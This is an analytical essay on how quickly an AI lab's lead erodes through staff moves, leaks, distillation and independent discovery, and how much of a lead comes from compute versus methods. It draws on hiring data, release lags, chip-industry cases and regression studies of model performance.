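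Zeki says DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, because 19.2 per cent of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6 per cent of joiners. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, then for every 100 people who left it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and hired about 31. It would still have been gaining specialists, though more slowly than other staff. Headcounts also don't show who left. In June 2026 DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and a leader of its Gemini project, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

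Some researchers work at several labs in quick succession. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reports that Metz rejoined OpenAI early in 2026 after working at Thinking Machines. He then joined Meta in August, his third frontier lab in eight months, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Anything he learned at OpenAI that spring and summer was still recent when he arrived at Meta.

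Public counts of researchers changing employer vary widely. Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) lists 51 moves by named researchers between leading labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026), made with the same tool for almost the same period, finds 21. Both reports were generated automatically, and Keenable does not check them. A hobby project described on HN Showcase has logged more than 240 moves, but it covers over 80 companies, not just the leading labs.

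All these lists lean towards people journalists have heard of. The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left xAI since SpaceX bought it in February 2026, some of them through layoffs or dismissals. That is as many people as Keenable's longest list has for the whole industry, though not all of them will have joined a rival. Larger datasets depend on what people put on their online profiles. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) leaves Meta out of its comparison of AI labs because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately. Zeki says it may be undercounting staff.

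None of these figures measures how much know-how moved. The closest broad evidence is a study of about 535 million employment records from the United States, Europe and South-East Asia. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how central each company was in the flow of AI staff between firms. A rise of one standard deviation in centrality was associated with a market value about 2.3 per cent higher the following year, after controlling for the size of the company's AI workforce. This fits the idea that where recruits come from matters, but investors may also like companies that attract good people. The data end in 2022, before the labs' most intense hiring.

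### Engineers who changed chip makers

Chip manufacturing has a longer record of such moves, and outsiders can check the results by cutting chips open. The best-known case is Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. He left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. Samsung began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips with a new transistor design in early 2015, several months ahead of TSMC's equivalent.

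TSMC accused Liang in court of passing on its secrets, which he denied. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. How much he helped Samsung remains disputed, because the company had thousands of its own engineers and had spent years developing chip technology with IBM. TSMC regained the lead in later generations of chips.

In 2017 Liang joined SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, which began making 14-nanometre chips in volume two years later. In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found a SMIC chip made with a 7-nanometre process. Liang wrote in 2020 that he and about 2,000 engineers had done the development work for five generations of chips in three years. SMIC also had generous state funding and imported equipment, so it is again hard to tell how much of the progress was due to him. SMIC still trails TSMC, partly because export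 controls bar it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that make chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and China has recruited some of its former engineers to help build one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. It produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about eighteen years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips, so the Chinese team could finish in far less time. The team had older ASML machines to take apart and people who had worked on them. The Next Web reports that Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese companies suspected of poaching its chip engineers.

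## How quickly do methods spread from one lab to another?

*How Rapidly Does Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) reports data from 100 American firms, collected long before there were AI labs. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they usually learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

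Using a rival's idea takes longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later American study, measured the most common delay between a scientific paper and the papers that cite it. Between firms, the delay was 3.3 years for science, compared with 4.8 years for technology using the same method. These delays include the time a citing firm usually spends reading the rival's work, doing some research of its own and writing it up.

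AI labs copy one another much faster than that. Outsiders can seldom see when a method reaches a rival lab, but they can see when the rival releases a product, so most of the evidence is release dates.

### How other labs reproduced GPT-3

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's design, its size (175 billion parameters) and the make-up of its training data, so other labs had the idea and much of the method from the day it was published. OpenAI sold access to the model but kept the weights and training code private.

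DeepMind was the quickest to follow GPT-3. By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, it had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, but it did not announce Gopher for another year. The South Korean internet company Naver announced a model of similar size twelve months after the paper, so an outsider going by announcements would have put it well ahead of DeepMind. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced one after about fourteen months. Meta took twenty-three months to produce OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, which it shared with researchers on request.

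The idea was public, so the differences must have had other causes. One was computing power, since training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which cost more than most universities and start-ups could afford. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, set out to reproduce GPT-3 and by February 2022 had a model about a ninth the size. Another cause was engineering skill. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts during two months of Meta's training run, according to its published log.

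Some labs also started late. Meta had plenty of chips and engineers but did not begin its main run until late 2021. It could presumably have started sooner if it had thought a copy of GPT-3 was worth the cost.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI published test results for o1, its first reasoning model, and said that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it withheld the training recipe. Rivals knew that the method worked and roughly how, but they had to work out the rest themselves.

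| Date | Event | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Journalists report on Q*, the OpenAI project behind o1 | 10 months before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers the public a preview of a reasoning model | 2.3 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba releases the weights of QwQ, a small reasoning model | 2.5 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 |
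| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a paper, and Moonshot AI presents Kimi k1.5 | 4.3 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model | 5.4 |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark, its first reasoning model | 18.8 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba are very unlikely to have started from nothing in September 2024, since both had results within eleven weeks. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement learning method for training models in mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, and it used the same method for R1. o1 probably just gave DeepSeek confidence in work it had already begun.

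Moonshot AI released a model on the same day as R1 that also relied on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have developed the method separately, or both may have followed the same hint from OpenAI. Being American did not help labs much. Anthropic recruits from the same circle of researchers as OpenAI, but its first reasoning model came out a month after R1. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek but took more than four times as long to release a reasoning model.

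*How far behind are open models* is an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the people who run one of them, WeirdML. It treats the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 as a clean measurement, because R1 passed several of the same scores that o1-preview had passed. But by the time R1 came out, OpenAI had released the full o1 and announced its successor, o3, in December 2024. The full o1 scored about 143 on Epoch AI's general index of model capability, and DeepSeek's improved R1 reached 142 in May 2025, more than five months after the full o1's release.

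### How far behind are the followers now?

Researchers usually measure the current gap by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. They take the score of the best open-weight model, find when a closed model first scored as high, and count the months in between. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the result also roughly measures how far China trails the United States. It may overstate that gap, because Chinese labs now seem to keep some of their best models closed.

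The tests differ a lot. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, both use general indices that combine many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* separates public benchmarks, whose questions developers can look up, from private ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields.

Two other studies tested only hacking skills: the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a test of how well models understand photographs of people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture.

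| Source | Date or period | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 in five fields | About 8 |
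| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model (Chinese) | 3 |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General index, best American open-weight model | 6 |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because of the rules for counting. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not significantly below the closed model's, which gives a lag of four months. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The size of the score gap suggests a lag of nearly seven months, since the average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index and Epoch AI finds that leading models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

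Public benchmarks probably overstate the followers' abilities. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more than closed ones. But private benchmarks can produce scores that are too low for Chinese models, because testers often run these models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and those servers may be badly configured. The private tests still deserve more weight, and I would put the gap in spring 2026 nearer eight months than four. Raschka's December estimate of three months comes from a single index and may be too low.

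The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days.

The gap also depends on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was four months behind on short hacking tasks. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI had fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. AISI had earlier measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

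The most optimistic claim for China followed the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the view that China was six to eight months behind. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index and trailed only two newer models. But GPT-5.5 had come out in April, and Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out.

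Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking, where *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest leading models.

Hacking is also a case where the leader tried to hold a capability back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself, only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that similarly capable models arrived within five months. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3, could not easily have copied a model it was not allowed to use, but it knew that such a model was possible, and Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June. Anthropic uses the case to criticise Z.ai's weak safeguards, so it has some interest in stressing how capable GLM-5.3 is.

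Press reports often give the gap between Chinese and US models as a percentage difference in test scores. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 per cent behind in June, down from 9 per cent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. Converting these gaps into months requires knowing how quickly the scores are rising. When the best models are close to the maximum score on a test, a small gap can also hide a large difference in usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1 despite the excitement about it, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that bring in Anthropic's revenue.

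### Why a release lag is not a leak rate

A release lag is the time between two products, and a leak is only one of the things that can shorten it. For a single capability, the arithmetic is:

release lag = raw lead − months the leader held its model back + months the follower held its model back

OpenAI took a long time to release o1. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, points out in *How useful is the information you get* that Q* existed by November 2023, 10 months before OpenAI released o1. R1 came out 14 months after the first reports of Q*. If Q* was already as good as o1-preview, and R1 was released without delay, OpenAI's raw lead was 14 months, though the release lag was only 4 months. Q* was probably a good deal weaker than o1-preview, so 14 months is an upper limit. OpenAI also finished pretraining GPT-4 about 7 months before releasing it.

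Public scores don't include models that a lab has not released. A leading lab that stops releasing models but continues its research will seem to be losing its lead, even if that lead is growing.

Independent discovery shortens the lag between labs without any leak, and it seems to account for part of DeepSeek's recipe for R1. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for how Z.ai keeps so close to the American labs is that it is very good at its work. Z.ai's predecessors released the first GLM model in March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT.

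Distillation raises a follower's scores without giving it the leader's methods, so the follower looks more advanced than it is. Shlegeris therefore thinks the capability gap between open-weight and closed models understates the gap in algorithms. Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests, as the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. One plausible reason is that a leader's public model refuses to write attacks, so a follower can collect few examples of them.

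Differences in computing power can make methods seem to spread more slowly than they do, because a lab short of chips can trail by months even with the same methods. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nearly six months after GPT-5 came out, and the model scored slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot AI's methods may therefore have been better than the ones OpenAI used for GPT-5, but distillation and tuning to the tests could also explain the close scores.

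### What a job at a leading lab is worth

A more direct approach is to ask how much sooner insiders learn things. In May 2026, Shlegeris imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He judged the two equally useful when *n* was 2.5. He says this is close to the median answer of the company staff he asked, though he did not conduct a proper survey and is not very sure of the figure.

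He reached it by considering three kinds of knowledge:

- Safety work. He thinks employees have their most important advantage here, because companies publish little about how they train a model's character or combine safety training with the rest.
- What new models can do. Insiders see models first, but by his account competition had pushed companies to release them soon after testing.
- Algorithms and model design. He considers this the least important area, partly because open-weight models are not far behind and give away much about how developers train them.

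The estimate is about information that would help someone make AI safer, so it does not measure what a rival lab would gain. Shlegeris sets aside details such as the mix of training data because they hardly affect his view of the risks, but a lab trying to copy a model would want those details. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he talks to staff at the leading companies all the time and some researchers have told him what seemed to be important trade secrets. Someone without those contacts would gain more from the job, and a competing lab might well gain more still.

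Shlegeris names three secrets that few people once knew, including the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind published the result in 2022, but people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew it. They may have found it independently or heard about it, and the dates alone don't show which.

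Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI, while keeping its use of reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning quiet, wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about the method. A lab can therefore misjudge its lead, and it has little reason to guard a secret it thinks is already out.

Third, OpenAI staff learned well before others that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not produce enormous gains on its own. Outsiders could not have learned this from any product.

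All three are now largely public, and Shlegeris suspects that there are fewer such secrets today. He also thinks that the leading companies have few secrets in common, so someone who joins one mostly learns that company's own. Internal restrictions still keep some information from ordinary employees. He guesses that becoming a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

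### When AI agents do the research

Most of these figures come from a time when people did nearly all the work of copying. AI agents can now do some of it, such as writing the code and running the experiments that turn an idea into a recipe. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced PaperBench, which tests agents on reproducing the results of 20 machine-learning papers, with all the code written by the agents themselves. The best agent earned 21 per cent of the marks. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning earned 41 per cent after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model earned 27 per cent.

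Models have improved a great deal since then. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reviewed the evidence in 2026. The length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, was doubling roughly every seven months. Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people at speeding up the training of an AI model in the same amount of time. On an open problem in AI safety, they improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent. The models had to propose and test hypotheses, much as a follower does when it knows roughly what a rival has achieved but not how.

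Computer security provides an example of an agent working from a hint. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can use it to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A rival's agents might similarly work out a method from a researcher's remark at a conference.

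Training methods are harder to rebuild because checking a guess takes more time and computing power. An agent can see within seconds whether an attack on a browser works, but testing a training recipe may take thousands of chips for days, and some problems appear only in the largest runs. Agents are therefore likely to speed up the parts of copying that depend on skilled labour, but not the parts that depend on chips. That would help followers with plenty of chips and few experienced staff more than it would help the Chinese labs, which are in roughly the opposite position.

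Know-how can also leave a lab through the agents it sells. If a lab trains a model on its own engineers' code, experiments and corrections, some of their skill ends up in a product that rivals can buy. A follower that cannot hire someone who can rescue a failing training run may be able to pay for a model that can. If the leader pauses but keeps its best coding model on sale, followers can keep using it for their research. The leader could restrict such use, but it is hard to tell a competitor's training code from any other customer's.

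So far, faster research inside the labs has not clearly shown up in their products. According to IFP, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend.

If one lab's research accelerates, its rivals may learn less from it. Shlegeris expects competition to keep pushing companies towards quick releases for now. But a company that was confident it was well ahead because its AI systems were speeding up its research would feel less pressure to release them, and could keep its best models for internal use. Rivals could not then distill those models and might not know what was possible. IFP describes the same widening gap between internal and public models, but mainly warns that it could concentrate power.

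Even companies that keep releasing products may reveal less. Shlegeris notes that they increasingly sell finished applications, such as research assistants, in which customers cannot see exactly what the model is doing. Laws can increase disclosure, though. California requires large developers to report to the state every three months on the risks of the models they use internally. Shlegeris also expects gossip to mostly stop once AI research speeds up sharply. By then, two months' notice would be far more valuable, because so much more would happen in that time.

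## How much of a lead is know-how and how much is computing power?

A rival can pick up a leader's methods from a remark or a new recruit, but it can't get the leader's chips that way. Leaks therefore do less damage to a lead that comes mostly from computing power.

### The case for secrets

The best-known argument that methods count for more comes from Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that within a few years secret methods would matter more than having a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. He assumed better methods raise efficiency by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, a lab that kept every discovery to itself would have a tenfold advantage after two years and a hundredfold advantage after four. By comparison, he thought US export controls made computing power perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese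 labs.

He also expected labs to hit a "data wall", when they would run out of text to train on. To build better models after that, they would need new methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on synthetic data (examples written by a model). A rival without these methods would be stuck, however many chips it had. He thought followers had stayed close because labs had published everything. Now that the leaders had stopped publishing, he expected a few American labs to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked.

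More than two years later, the best open-weight models are only months behind. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who made an exception for leaks, but it is hard to explain by leaks alone. Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning was the kind of breakthrough he had in mind, and DeepSeek had begun work on something similar before o1 came out. His prediction also assumes that each year's measured gain in efficiency reflects a year's worth of new secrets, which later research has cast doubt on.

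### 809 models and one equation

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of a model's performance comes from computing power and how much from methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

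Y = β₀ + β log C + δ + ν + ε

Y is the model's score, written as the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers after correcting for guessing. C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which they calculated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. β₀ is a constant, and the logarithm of C is to base 10. The other four terms divide up the score.

| Term | What it captures | Estimated size |
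|---|---|---|
| β log C | Computing power used in training | Ten times the computing power multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2 |
| δ | Progress shared by all developers, by release period | Equivalent to 7.5 times the computing power between the first period and the last |
| ν | The developer's own advantage, or "secret sauce" | Equivalent to up to 61 times the computing power, compared with small developers |
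| ε | Everything else about the individual model | A 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles |

The term ν covers any persistent gap in scores between two developers that release models in the same period with equal computing power, and ε covers whatever the first three terms cannot explain. If a model gets half its answers right, the equation predicts that it would get 69 per cent right with ten times the computing power.

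Dividing an effect by β converts it into computing power. For the last period, δ is 0.692 and β is 0.789, which gives a multiple of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would typically have needed about 7.5 times as much computing power as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. The coefficient for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is already 0.702, so the estimates show no further shared progress after that.

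Across all 809 models, computing power explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, the developer's identity 14 per cent and shared progress less than 10 per cent. Nearly half is unexplained (ε). At the frontier, computing power accounts for most of a model's performance. Its share is 77 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The paper bases its headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent on these two shares.

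The score rose from 30 to 85 per cent between those two models, and training computing power rose about 5,000-fold. Y rose by 2.5. Computing power contributed +2.9, enough to produce the whole improvement by itself. Shared progress contributed +0.7 and the change of developer +0.3. The individual model effect was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its computing power less effectively, compared with OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 did compared with Meta's.

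Below the frontier, methods matter much more. In January 2023, a Google model passed 15 per cent, scoring 16.6 per cent after roughly 10^23.1 operations of training. A later Nvidia model scored 18 per cent with 10^21.4, about a fiftieth as many. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to that reduction. Including smaller developers, the computing power needed to pass 15 per cent fell almost 8,000-fold. During these years, better methods mostly reduced the computing power needed to match existing results, while the best models improved because their developers used more chips.

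### Problems with the estimate

The developer effect, ν, combines things that would leak in different ways. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering skill. They estimate that Microsoft used its computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which Epoch AI mentions as an example of what synthetic data can do.

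Distillation can have a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing power. The formula for C leaves out the computing power used to train the teacher, so some of what looks like a developer's secret is computing power used earlier on another model. An employee who changed jobs could describe the technique but would not have the dataset or the teacher.

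The estimates are least precise for the labs whose secrets would matter most in a pause. By the same conversion, OpenAI's coefficient gives an advantage of about 10 times over small developers, compared with about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen models, but OpenAI's margin of error is so wide that it may have had no advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't disclose their training compute, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. When they dropped the models with estimated figures, DeepSeek V3 became the best model of the last period. Computing power was still the largest contributor to its improvement over Llama 2 70B, at +1.5, against +0.7 for shared progress.

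The 41-fold spread between models, after allowing for developer and release period, probably comes partly from errors in the data and partly from real differences, such as some models being specialised and some training runs going better than others. If much of the spread is real, a thief who learned everything a lab knew could still train a mediocre model.

MMLU-Pro is also only one test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, computing power still accounted for about three-quarters of the best models' performance, but shared progress was worth 11 times the computing power and the spread between individual models was 186-fold. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of test can decide the answer. A developer with few chips eventually gets close to one with many on a test where scores stop at 100 per cent, but the gap may never close if the measure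 is the longest task a model can complete. Using the ratio of right to wrong answers reduces this problem, but a multiple-choice exam still doesn't test abilities such as programming independently for days.

The data end in March 2025, and the researchers left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the computing power these models use while answering. With those models included, the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier was smaller, although computing power remained the largest factor. The equation also includes in the effect of computing power the know-how that large training runs require, such as how to handle the hardware failures that interrupted Meta's copy of GPT-3. A company that bought the chips without hiring engineers who have this know-how would probably score lower than the equation predicts.

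### Methods that need many chips

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace where the measured gains in efficiency came from. They started from an earlier estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, the same trend that RAND reports as a halving every eight months.

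Researchers trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how this affected the computing power needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data and for changes they could not test, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

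They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gave an early transformer a 352-fold advantage over an LSTM. The move to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which Shlegeris counts among the secrets that few people once knew, also matters more at scale and added another 3.7-fold. All other changes added 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms.

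The figures for 2023 are extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformer had about 29 million parameters. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the paper for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also left a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data or many small innovations. The basic pattern is more certain than the exact multipliers because it appeared within the range they tested.

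Much of the efficiency that the leading labs gained each year may have come from running the same public methods on more chips, including the transformer, public since 2017, and the Chinchilla result, public since 2022. If so, a rival that stole the leader's notes would get none of that part of the gain without the chips, and Aschenbrenner was wrong to treat the yearly trend as a growing stock of secrets.

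*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by an author with no experience of training language models, reaches a similar view. It estimates that all other improvements to the core training algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 per cent a year. Much other engineering work adapts software to particular chips, so a follower that uses Huawei's chips would gain little from work done for Nvidia's.

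But a follower with few chips may need a tip about a method whose benefits grow with scale more than anyone. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method can look unimpressive in a small trial, so a lab that can run only small trials may reject it. Finding the mistake that the Chinchilla laws corrected took many large training runs, but anyone could pass on the correction in a sentence. The follower would gain less from the method than the leader does, but would not need experiments that it lacks the chips to run.

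Know-how may also matter more now than it did in either dataset. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth ten times the pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. Epoch AI published one researcher's best guess that better software, including data and post-training, now cuts the computing power needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The researcher called the evidence shoddy. According to the same article, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Labs publish little about data and post-training, so their most valuable secrets are probably in those areas.

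### The gap in chips

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could draw, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that the centre was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000).

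Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site in China. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Epoch AI examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger should have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger*. That would still be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

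Comparisons between whole countries give a somewhat smaller gap. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about 9 to 1, while Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) puts it at roughly 7 to 1. The gap in new chips is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power, though this is not a forecast of the national gap because China can buy chips from other suppliers.

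The gap in computing power is smaller between individual labs than between the two countries, because several American companies share the country's chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Research speeds up less than computing power grows because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. Chips protect an American lab's lead much less if it pauses alone, because some of its American rivals have similar computing power.

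### Splitting an invented lead

Suppose a follower has 1 unit of computing power and methods with an efficiency of 1. The leader has 10 units and methods 5 times as efficient, and has already used all of this to train its best model.

| Situation | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, both train | 10 × 5 = 50 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 50 |
| All methods leak, both train | 10 × 5 = 50 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10 |
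| No leak, leader stops training | 50 in its finished model, 0 for new ones | 1 × 1 = 1 | 50, but shrinking |
| All methods leak, leader stops training | 50 in its finished model, 0 for new ones | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10, but shrinking |

If every method leaks while both sides keep training, the ratio falls by four-fifths, from 50 to 10. The effect on test scores is smaller because performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. Using the value of β that Mertens and colleagues estimated, a follower that scored 50 per cent before the leak, against the leader's 79 per cent, would score 63 per cent after it. If the leaked methods depended on scale and were worth only a factor of 3 on the follower's smaller training runs, the leader would still be ahead by about 17 to 1.

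If the leader stops training, its lead is one finished model, and the follower gets closer each time it adds chips or trains for longer. After the leak, a follower that doubles its chips has an effective compute of 10, and the leader's advantage falls to 5 to 1. Without the leak, the same doubling would have taken the follower only from 1 to 2, leaving it behind by 25 to 1. The leak is worth a factor of 5 whether or not the leader stops training, but a leader that has stopped is no longer using its chips to widen the gap again. The catch-up time then depends on how quickly the follower can add chips and improve its methods.

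A paused leader's best model gives rivals a fixed level of performance to reach, and Mertens and colleagues found that methods matter most when developers are trying to reach a fixed level with less computing power. Their fiftyfold reduction in computing power was for small models reaching a low score, so it may not carry over to a frontier model. If even part of it does, a leak would hurt a paused lab more than one would expect from the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

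The example also depends on who the follower is. If we replace the 10 with 3.5, Parrack's figure for two individual labs, the original lead is 17.5 to 1, and a complete leak reduces it to 3.5 to 1. Methods then account for more of the lead than chips do. If two American labs had equal computing power, the leader's only remaining advantage after a complete leak would be its finished model, which the follower could match with one training run of the same size.

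During a pause, the leader's chips can still run existing models for customers and for safety research, and the lab can restart training at any time. In a partial slowdown, the chips can also help preserve the lead. Parrack argues that the United States could limit its research to China's pace, or somewhat above it, and use the remaining computing power for safety, security and deployment. By that reasoning, a lab with 3.5 times its rival's computing power and equally good models would need only about two-sevenths of its computing power to keep up. It would also keep discovering new methods to replace the ones that leak, which a lab that stopped all research could not do.

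## How long does a lead last once the leader stops?

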